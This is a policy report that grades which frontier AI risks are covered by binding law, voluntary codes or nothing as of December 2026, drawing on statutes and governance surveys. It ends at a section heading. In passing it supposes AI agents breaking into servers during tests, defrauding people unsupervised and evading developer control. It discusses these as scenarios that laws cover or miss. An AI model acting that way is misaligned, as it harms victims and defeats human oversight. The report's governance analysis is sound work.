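# Coverage gaps in frontier AI governance: the risks and safeguards that no binding rule addresses

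## What counts as a gap, and which rules are in force

Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, agreements and company policies that apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a small number of other developers train these models. Until 2025, most of this governance was voluntary, at least outside China. Developers published safety policies, signed pledges at summits and decided for themselves when to give outside testers access. The European Union, South Korea and several US states now have binding laws, and China has added to its existing rules. All of these laws omit some risks or safeguards, in some cases deliberately.

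A governance element is one part of oversight, such as reporting incidents to the state, auditing a developer, or halting a release. In this report, a coverage gap is a risk or governance element that has no binding rule, or whose only binding rule excludes the cases that actually occur. The second kind of gap is easy to miss because anyone who only counts statutes will mark the element as covered.

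In this report, a rule is binding only if a law sets the duty, some body can enforce it, and a breach brings a penalty or an order. A commitment, code or accord that a company may leave without legal penalty is voluntary, even if the company signed it formally and has kept to it so far.

### Five questions and four grades

A duty can miss a case at several separate points, so it helps to take them one at a time.

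1. Who owes the duty? The US state laws put most of their duties on developers above a revenue line. A company that merely hosts or adapts somebody else's model may owe nothing.
2. What event or stage triggers it? If a duty begins at public release, months of internal testing pass before it applies.
3. Which models does it reach? Legislators usually draw this line by the amount of computation that went into training.
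4. Who checks? It may be a regulator, an outside auditor or a court, or nobody until something has gone wrong.
5. What follows a breach? A fine, an order to change course, a lawsuit, or nothing.

An element is graded "binding" when all five questions have answers in law and those answers fit the cases that occur. It is "binding but narrow" when all five have answers in law but real cases fall outside one of them. California's duty to report incidents is an example, since most of its triggers require that someone has already been harmed. "Voluntary" means that the only mechanism is a commitment a company can drop. "None" means that there is no substantive commitment either.

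The phrase "cases that occur" means that a rule is narrow if real events of the kind the element is meant to cover keep falling outside its terms. A rule about mass-casualty events is not narrow merely because no such event has happened. Judging whether a rule is narrow requires looking at actual events, because reading the statutes alone can't settle it.

Each grade applies to one element in one jurisdiction on one date. A statute can be binding on publication and contain nothing on security against theft. An enacted duty that starts in 2027 or 2028 does not bind anyone in December 2026, and it does not cover incidents that happen before it starts. The grades do not measure strength. A duty backed by a fine is binding whether the fine is $20,000 or $500 million, and the difference matters only under the fifth question.

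### The instruments as of December 2026

Most of these laws identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Compute is a crude proxy for capability, but it has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. California's statute requires officials to consider that sort of predictability, among other factors, when they recommend changes to its definitions. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives the EU threshold as 10²⁵ operations. The US states and South Korea set theirs at 10²⁶, ten times as high.

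*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", to evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice.

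The Act is accompanied by a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can use to show that they meet those duties. Most of the relevant providers have signed it. Nobody can fine a company for leaving the Code, but Article 101 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, directs the Commission to take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", as defined in the statute (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), the law inspired similar frameworks in two other states.

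The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is one of them. An amendment moved it closer to California's law by cutting its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Unlike California's law, the act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

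The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats most of what the other two contain and adds a yearly audit by an outside body. The governor signed it in July 2026, but the audit requirement does not begin until 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of models above its compute threshold to identify and reduce risks over the life of the model and to maintain a system for responding to safety incidents. Its fines are far smaller than the EU's, and the science ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any.

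China's Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services that a company offers to the public on the mainland. They impose duties about content and training data, and they require a security assessment for influential services. They exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public.

A separate Chinese regulation requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. This includes AI developers that run networks in China, although the regulation was not written for frontier models.

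The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release by agreement with the developers.

The US federal government has no binding rules for frontier AI either. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote in November 2026 that several bipartisan bills would mandate audits, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms, but that none had become law. The government's existing measures are voluntary. They are a review process for new models under a June 2026 executive order (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026) and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

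| Instrument | In effect | Threshold | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Signatories only | None of its own | None |
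| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations; for most duties also revenue above $500 million | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for filings | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | As in California | Attorney General; state emergency agency for filings | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
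| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations for the safety duties | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | No compute line; services to the public | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Other statutes set the fines; regulators can suspend a service |
| China, cybersecurity incident reporting | 1 November 2025 | No compute line; network operators | Cyberspace Administration | 10 million yuan, under the Cybersecurity Law |
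| United Kingdom | No statute | – | – | – |
| United States, federal | No statute | – | – | – |

Of the three US state laws in the table, only California's is in force in December 2026, so its frontier-specific duties are the first to check for any 2026 event in the United States. Connecticut has a fourth law, which Tam describes as narrower and centred on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

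The penalties also differ by more than is obvious from the table. For a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, the EU ceiling is $600 million. California's is $1 million per violation, so the Attorney General would have to prove six hundred violations to reach the same sum. The difference is smaller, but still large, at the bottom of the range. A company with €500 million in turnover faces an EU ceiling of €15 million, because the percentage of turnover and the fixed amount are equal at that size.

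All three state laws allow a state agency to designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least equivalent to the state's own, and a developer may then comply with the federal rule instead. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits. A voluntary review process is unlikely to qualify, but Latham & Watkins suggests that developers watch this option in case the administration goes beyond voluntary review.

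### A covered element: California's safety framework

Despite these gaps, the law does cover some elements of frontier AI governance, including the published safety framework. SB 53 calls this a "frontier AI framework" and defines it as documented technical and organisational procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes, in certain listed ways, to mass casualties or to more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident.

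The duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must write the framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it.

The duty applies continuously, without a triggering event, and requires a review at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

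The framework must apply to all of the developer's frontier models. Splitting up the training is fairly unlikely to keep a model outside the definition, because computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The ten topics that a framework must address extend beyond products on sale to include the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model; anyone with a copy can run it) and the risks of the developer's internal use of its own models.

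Singer and colleagues describe the idea behind the statute as "trust but verify": companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify their claims. For frameworks, the statute is much more specific about the companies' role than about verification. It doesn't require any official to approve a framework, or even to read one. The Attorney General can sue. Employees who work on these risks can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the developer may not retaliate against them. Everyone else can read the published version, minus anything the developer has redacted to protect trade secrets or security.

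A developer that fails to publish a compliant framework, or fails to comply with the one it published, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can bring a civil action to recover the penalty.

The grade is binding because all five questions have an answer and large developers publish frameworks in the ordinary course of business. The element was voluntary until SB 53 attached a penalty to failing to publish. The legislature noted in the statute's opening findings that the major developers had already adopted frameworks as industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

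The statute, however, covers whether a developer has a framework and follows it, but not the framework's quality. California requires a document that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic; New York will require one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it, which is a little stricter. Neither statute sets a level of danger at which a developer must act. A company could openly choose very high thresholds and still comply. It could also lower its standards later if it publishes the change and its reasons in time. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024.

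Because a developer is liable for breaking its own framework, every specific promise in it is a possible violation, and a cautious lawyer might advise making vaguer ones. Still, California can now enforce a commitment for as long as the company keeps it in its framework, which the state could not do before 2026.

### The objection from general law

Laws that never mention AI still apply to the companies that build it and the people who use it. Somebody who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers commits a crime. A company that exposes personal data may have to notify a regulator, and a maker of defective products may have to pay damages. On this view, a missing AI rule need not be a gap, and a list of missing AI rules mostly shows that its author overlooked these general laws.

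The AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois support the objection. All three legislatures evidently expected general law to keep applying, since they provided that the new duties add to duties under other law and do not limit existing rights or remedies. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits for breaches of the AI statute itself, so victims there can sue only under general law.

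Regulators have also used general law to investigate AI, without needing an AI-specific rule. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X, the social network, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the investigation concerned X's Grok tool and began after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform.

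But the Commission could act because X runs a large platform. A developer that sold the same model without running a platform would not have been in the same position. The EU also banned AI systems that generate such material, with effect from 2 December 2026, so its legislators did not think the platform law made a specific rule redundant.

A bigger difficulty is that criminal law and product liability apply mostly after the harm, when a prosecutor or a victim knows that something happened and can show who caused it. They may well make developers more careful beforehand, but they do not require anyone to audit a developer, test a model before the developer's staff start using it, or tell a regulator about a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't). Computer-crime statutes have the further problem that they usually depend on what a person intended. If an AI agent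 breaks into a stranger's server during a test that its developer believed was sealed off, perhaps nobody intended the break-in.

Legislatures can also take general law away. In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a different text from the SB 315 that became law. As introduced, the bill would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by its model if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Somebody presumably thinks that ordinary liability law has force against AI developers, since otherwise the exemption would be unnecessary. But a single statute like this could remove most of that force.

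General law should count as coverage wherever it passes the same five-question test as an AI statute. The grade for liability depends on general law, which is the main rule there. A right to sue after harm occurs does not count as coverage for elements that have to work before anyone is hurt, such as audits or testing. Where no court or regulator has yet applied a general law to a frontier model, the law's reach remains uncertain, so it is not enough to raise a grade to binding.

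The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets a binding reporting duty that covers some AI incidents. Organisations must notify a regulator of a personal data breach, normally within 72 hours, and can be fined for failing to do so. The duty applies only when personal data is exposed, so an AI agent that breaks into a system and takes only source code does not trigger it. The duty to notify the regulator also falls on the organisation that controls the data. When an AI agent breaks into another company's records, that organisation is usually the victim, and the agent's developer may not have to notify the regulator.

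## What two surveys of existing rules found

Two research projects have mapped AI governance broadly enough to suggest where the coverage gaps are. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted how many governance documents address each of 24 risks. For the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), researchers rated 24 countries on mechanisms such as incident reporting. (That both projects have a 24 in them is a coincidence.)

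Neither survey measures coverage gaps directly, because a document can discuss a risk at length without binding anyone, and a country can have an effective mechanism that is entirely voluntary.

### Scoring a thousand documents

The MIT and CSET researchers started from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. AGORA includes only documents that directly and substantively address AI, which leaves out most general law. The researchers compared a thousand documents with each of the 24 risks in MIT's taxonomy, which range from unfair discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They used a language model to make the 24,000 judgements this required.

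The model gives every pair of document and risk a score from 1 to 3. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, set out the rubric:

- **1, no coverage.** The document does not mention the risk.
- **2, minimal coverage.** The document mentions the risk in a few sentences at most and describes no specific measures against it.
- **3, good coverage.** The document explicitly describes measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

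A document can score a 2 or a 3 only if it addresses the risk itself. For example, describing oversight bodies does not count as covering "governance failure" unless the document explains how those bodies might fail.

A score of 3 means only that the text is detailed. A bill that sets out a careful procedure gets a 3 even if Congress never votes on it, and so does a thorough voluntary guideline.

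CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then ran it on more than 950 documents in the archive. In April 2026 CSET announced that the project had passed 1,000 documents.

The pilot tested the model on only six documents, which is a small sample, especially for the rarer risks. Only 9 of the 684 US federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied mention risks from interactions between AI systems. At that rate, a set of six would most likely contain none. Unless the researchers picked such a document on purpose, the pilot couldn't test whether the model recognises these risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the current results as indicative and is still working on a systematic validation.

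### Breadth and depth in US federal documents

Hung and colleagues used the scores for 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or an enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each risk, they calculated breadth, the share of all 684 documents that mention it (a score of 2 or 3), and depth, the share of the documents mentioning it that also describe measures (a score of 3).

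| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that describe measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | undefined |

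System security covers weaknesses that let someone break into or manipulate an AI system. Of the 684 documents, 332 (48.5%) mention it, but only 73 describe what anyone should do about it. Those 73 are 22% of the documents that mention system security (its depth) and about one in nine of the full set.

Misalignment is the risk that an AI system pursues its own goals against the intentions of the people who build or use it. Of the 684 federal documents, 38 mention this risk (5.6%), and ten of those 38 describe measures against it (26.3%). Many more documents, 73, contain system security measures, but they make up a smaller share of the documents that mention system security.

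Depth is also unstable when few documents mention a risk. If the model had given two of those ten documents a score of 2, the depth for misalignment would be 21%, slightly below that for system security.

It is safer to compare risks with the same breadth. Misalignment, exposure to toxic content and environmental harm each have 38 mentions. Seventeen of the documents on toxic content describe measures, compared with ten for misalignment and two for environmental harm.

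Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact. The systems might collude, for instance, or a failure might spread from one to the next. Nine documents (1.3%) mention these risks, and one of the nine describes measures to address them. That is 11%, but a percentage of nine documents means very little, and Hung and colleagues flag the small number.

No document mentions AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that deserve protection. Its breadth is therefore zero, and its depth is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

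Better-known risks also usually get only brief mentions. Federal documents mention 23 of the 24 risks at least once, but for each of the 23, fewer than half of the documents that mention it describe measures for it. The share is highest for toxic content, at 44.7%.

Much the same risks get the least coverage in the full archive. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the five covered by the fewest documents are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work and culture, power centralisation and environmental harm. This is only weak confirmation, because US federal documents make up most of the archive and the two sets overlap heavily.

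### Expert ratings and the sector comparison

Low coverage matters more if the risk is serious. To measure seriousness, Hung and colleagues used a survey from late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that survey, which asked 272 experts about the same 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds so that they can correct their views without deferring to the most renowned among them.

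The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, according to the team's summary, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*. The team defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. A loss of $100 billion is a far lower threshold than a million deaths, so the result doesn't show how many experts expected mass death.

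Dangerous capabilities and power centralisation were both among the five risks from which the panel expected the most severe harm, according to summaries by Noetel (2026) and Saeri, who co-wrote the study. Forty federal documents describe measures against dangerous capabilities, but only one describes measures against power centralisation.

Hung and colleagues did not compare the risks in this way. They used another part of the survey, in which the experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors is to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the sector's share of attention, which is the proportion of documents on a risk that also mention the sector:

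divergence = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − sector share

For fraud and scams, the experts gave finance a 5, which becomes 1 after rescaling. Only 20% of the documents that cover fraud mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

The researchers summarized each sector as the root mean square of its 24 divergences, which gives extra weight to the largest ones. They also calculated a second version that accounts for depth by replacing the sector share with the geometric mean of the share and an adjusted depth. The adjustment keeps a mention without detail from counting as zero. A sector that appears in half of the documents on a risk, but never in any detail, gets √(0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.22, instead of 0.5.

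Finance has the widest divergence in the first version, and finance and health care have the two widest in the second. The experts' median rating for finance was 5 on 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention the sector. National security has 415 mentions. The result for finance holds up fairly well when Hung and colleagues change their assumptions. Health care's ranking is less certain, because it trades places with national security if the adjustment for shallow mentions is smaller.

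The size of a divergence means little by itself. A middling rating of 3 becomes 0.5 after rescaling, but few sectors appear in half of the documents on a given risk, so almost every sector seems to get too little attention. Hung and colleagues therefore treat the figures as a ranking and do not claim to have measured a regulatory gap.

Even the ranking is weak evidence that banks and hospitals lack rules. Both sectors are heavily regulated, mostly by laws that AGORA leaves out because they don't mention AI. The comparison also has little bearing on frontier developers, because it concerns the sectors where AI might do damage. A new rule for banks that use AI could leave the company that trained the model with no duty.

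### What the document counts leave out

The headline counts do not separate enacted laws from bills. The count of 73 documents on system security therefore doesn't show whether a duty exists today, since any number of them may be proposals that were never enacted. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly measure "documentary attention". The counts are better evidence when they are low. If only one federal document in six years, enacted or proposed, describes measures against multi-agent risks, a detailed federal statute on the subject is unlikely to exist.

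That inference does not extend beyond the United States, because AGORA contains mostly American documents and a risk missing from federal documents may well appear in a European or Chinese law. Hung and colleagues also did not systematically examine state laws, which include the main American statutes on frontier models.

Every document also counts equally in the totals, whatever it does. One enacted document deals with a National Weather Service fellowship programme in hydrology and discusses AI as a possible research priority. It counts for as much as a major executive order.

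The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the classifier tends to label a document as covering a risk when the text merely contains the language of governance. The problem is worst for "governance failure", the risk that oversight doesn't keep up with the technology. The classifier counted 267 federal documents that mention this risk and 107 that describe measures, more than for any other risk. In a note on its *AI Governance Map*, the team warns that the classifier does not interpret the category well enough for anyone to use the result.

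Most government documents about AI describe some kind of oversight, so a model that labels oversight as a failure of oversight will find that risk in almost all of them. Hung and colleagues still list governance among the risks that receive the most attention. It would be better to drop that part of the finding and keep the parts on system security and robustness.

The known bias inflates the counts, which is another reason to trust the low counts more than the high ones. The model could still miss a risk that a document discusses in unfamiliar words.

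The choice of documents also affects the ranking. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports scores for prominent AI policies across eight categories of risk. Alignment and control has the highest average (1.04), whereas misalignment is among the less mentioned risks in the federal documents. Prominent AI policies probably deal with advanced AI more often than the federal archive does, since the archive also includes documents on subjects such as hydrology fellowships. Economic and systemic risks have the lowest average in the post (0.30), and most economic risks also rank near the bottom in the federal documents, so their neglect seems to depend less on the choice of documents.

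### Twenty-four countries and twenty-two indicators

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, tried to find out whether anyone operates the mechanisms that the documents describe, which a count of documents can't show. Its assessment covers 13 high-income countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and South Korea, and 11 others, including China, Brazil and India.

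The researchers split 22 indicators into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They looked for evidence in laws, official websites, company documents and similar public sources. They recorded the institutions and laws that existed on 31 August 2026, and enforcement and other actions going back to the start of 2024.

A country's facts then determine its tier on each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. The researchers don't add up points. Each tier has its own conditions, and the country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets. For incident reporting, the conditions are roughly these:

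- **S:** The country has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, an arrangement for sharing information about incidents, and a published record of officials receiving or handling a specific incident. In addition, either its rules cover near misses or officials have responded to incidents listed in public databases.
- **A:** The country has the channel, the duty and the published record.
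- **B:** The country has a channel, a duty or a sharing arrangement, or else both a published record and an official response to incidents in the databases.
- **C:** The country has only one of those two signs of official action.
- **D:** The country has none of these.

The World Internet Conference calls tiers S and A "relatively stable arrangements", and its main results show how many countries fall into either tier. Six of the 24 countries do so for incident reporting.

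The number of countries that legally require frontier developers to report incidents may differ from six. It could be higher, because a country with a strict reporting law but no published case gets a B. It could also be lower, because the reporting duty may concern any kind of AI system. The indicator's name mentions near misses, but a country can reach the top tier without covering them.

The other indicators need the same care. The last column of this table gives something a country can lack and still reach tier A.

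| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A | What tier A does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 | Any binding rule |
| Information disclosure | 10 | A duty to publish safety information; a duty to label AI-generated content is enough |
| Independent verification | 10 | A law that makes verification compulsory |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 | A duty to warn victims abroad |
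| Incident reporting and near misses | 6 | Coverage of near misses |
| Deployment controls | 5 | A rule specific to frontier models |
| Data, supply-chain and open-source governance | 5 | A rule on open models |

For cross-border notification, for instance, a country needs to have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and to have either signed an information-sharing agreement that covers AI or issued a safety notice jointly with a foreign agency. A country could meet these requirements and still not notify a foreign company whose servers an AI agent has just broken into.

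The figure for open-source governance is even harder to interpret. A country qualifies for tier A if it has rules on training data and security requirements for suppliers, its data-protection authority has taken action, and it has investigated a data problem. Any of the five countries in that tier may therefore lack a rule about open-weight models. A country that has such a rule but has never investigated anything would not be among the five.

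Tier A for deployment controls is demanding because it requires an authority to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. But decisions by data-protection, consumer and competition authorities count, and restricting a chatbot over personal data does not show that an authority could halt the release of a dangerous model.

Comparing one indicator with another is risky because the tests differ so much. Sixteen countries reach the top two tiers on standards and six on incident reporting, which fits the World Internet Conference's conclusion that institutions are further along than practical mechanisms. But some of the difference comes from the conditions each indicator sets. A country can meet those for standards by adopting an international standard word for word, taking part in the relevant international committee and publishing a work plan. For incident reporting, it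 needs a law, a working channel and a real incident that officials have handled in public.

The tiers are the researchers' own judgement from public sources. A "no" means they found no evidence, and countries vary in how much they publish. Researchers at Chinese institutions and the conference wrote the assessment, which covers China, although Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the programme behind it. The appendix gives the conditions for every tier, so an outsider can dispute a particular fact. The assessment doesn't give countries overall scores or rankings.

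The researchers counted only rules that specifically address AI, so general cybersecurity and data-protection law does not count toward a country's tier. AGORA similarly excludes such law.

State and provincial rules count towards a country's tier, so a California statute can improve the tier of the whole United States. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, so a single EU law can change the tiers of three of the 24 countries at once, even though it reflects only one decision to regulate.

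### Why independent verification scores above 40%

The most surprising result is for independent verification and continuous compliance review, where ten of the 24 countries (42%) reach tier S or A, the same number as for disclosure. But no frontier AI law currently requires developers to undergo regular outside audits, because the Illinois requirement has not taken effect.

The explanation is in the conditions for tier A. A country first needs one of two things:

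- a law that requires specified AI systems to undergo outside assessment, certification or a safety assessment by an authority before use
- an evaluation or certification scheme that the government runs or recognises, which may be voluntary

It then needs either a requirement to keep supervising or reassessing AI systems after deployment, or an official programme that has published findings on specific systems or organisations since 2024.

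A country can meet both conditions without requiring anyone to do anything. The government recognises a voluntary certificate, some companies apply for it, and the scheme publishes its conclusions about them. Those companies might make medical software or customer-service tools. They need not include a frontier developer, and no one has to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Countries that rely on a law might not require frontier audits either, since the law can cover any specified type of AI system.

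The United Kingdom might qualify through the voluntary route. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from its AI Security Institute draws on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference. The evaluations are serious technical work, probably closer to what a frontier audit would require than most certificates are, but developers take part by choice.

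## Which risks the laws name and which they leave out

Document counts give a rough idea of which risks legislators write about. A frontier developer's obligations on a given risk depend on a few definitions, mainly "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act and "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53. Both definitions cover biological weapons and models that escape human control. They differ on most other risks, especially harm that builds up slowly or has no single cause.

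### The EU's four mandatory risks

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act defines a systemic risk broadly, as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of victims.

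The actual list of risks is in the voluntary Code of Practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four risks that signatories must always assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes significantly easier or worse.
- Loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
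- Large and sophisticated cyberattacks that the model makes significantly easier or worse, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code gives examples, including major accidents, discrimination, harm to public mental health or democratic processes, and concentration of power. Signatories judge which risks meet the Act's definition of systemic. They must assess those in the same way as the mandatory four, but can drop the rest.

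While the Code was still a draft, the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, objected to this arrangement on the grounds that a code should not narrow a law that legislators had already agreed on. The letter raised concerns about models that help to manipulate elections, contribute to discrimination or restrict the freedom of information. The final Code covers much of the election problem under harmful manipulation. Discrimination and freedom of information are only on the list of examples, so the objection still has some force for those two.

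A provider that hasn't signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55, and the Commission can fine it for neglecting them. The Commission would base its case on the Act's definition of systemic risk, not on the Code's list.

### California's three conditions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk much more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that also meets three conditions.

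The first is size. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also arise from a single incident. Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
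- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The statute excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from a combination of the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

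The single-incident condition excludes a lot of harm that would otherwise qualify. If an unsupervised AI agent defrauded 100,000 people of $20,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, twice the statutory amount, and theft by false pretence is on the list. But if each fraud counts as a separate incident, the largest is worth only $20,000, so the risk would not be catastrophic under the statute, although the risk of a single $1.1 billion theft would be.

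SB 53 does not define "incident" for this purpose, so the Attorney General could argue that the whole campaign is one incident. That argument seems plausible if one agent commits all the frauds in a weekend, but much less so if thousands of agents, working for different customers, commit them over two years.

There is a reasonable case for the condition. A model with hundreds of millions of users could contribute to a billion dollars of damage through small errors alone, as any widely used product might. Without some limit of this kind, a model's risks could count as catastrophic mainly because many people use it. However, the condition also allows a developer to comply in full while ignoring a harm that grows by a few cases a day.

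The EU definition has no equivalent condition. Under the Code, compounding effects and wide reach even count toward a risk being systemic.

Like California, New York and Illinois define the risks they cover as mass casualties or very large damage from a single incident that happens in one of several listed ways. Their laws differ from California's more in what they require than in the risks they cover. South Korea's duty to identify and reduce risks is broad enough to include almost any risk discussed here. China's Interim Measures concern content and training data, so they relate more closely to manipulation than to weapons or loss of control.

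### Assessment, mitigation or disclosure

The EU requires both assessment and mitigation. Under the Code, a developer writes scenarios for each systemic risk, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and, according to CSET, must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable. The developer must complete the full process before placing the model on the market, with lighter tests along the way. The weak point is that the developer writes the criteria for "acceptable", although it must justify them and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

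California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, when it deploys a new model, summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The law sets no mitigation standard, so a developer must implement only the safeguards that its framework promises.

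Within each law, most of the five questions have the same answer for every risk. The same developers owe the duty, for the same models, to the same enforcer and under the same penalties. The risks differ in whether the law's terms fit the events that occur. The grades below are for December 2026. "None" for California means SB 53 doesn't cover the risk, though a developer may have a voluntary policy.

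| Risk | EU duty | EU grade | California duty | California grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons | Assess and mitigate | Binding | Disclose and follow own framework | Binding |
| Cyberattack | Assess and mitigate | Binding, but disputed for models in testing | Disclose and follow own framework | Binding but narrow |
| Loss of control | Assess and mitigate | Binding, but disputed for models in testing | Disclose and follow own framework | Binding but narrow |
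| Manipulation | Assess and mitigate | Binding | No duty | None |
| Automated AI research | Assess and mitigate as a source of loss of control | Binding but narrow | Disclose only if it could lead to a listed catastrophe | Binding but narrow |
| Interaction among agents | Assess and mitigate as a source of other risks | Binding but narrow | Disclose only if it could lead to a listed catastrophe | Binding but narrow |
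| Slow or cumulative harm | Assess and mitigate if systemic | Binding but narrow | No duty | None |
| Concentration of power | Consider, under the Code | Voluntary | No duty | None |

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

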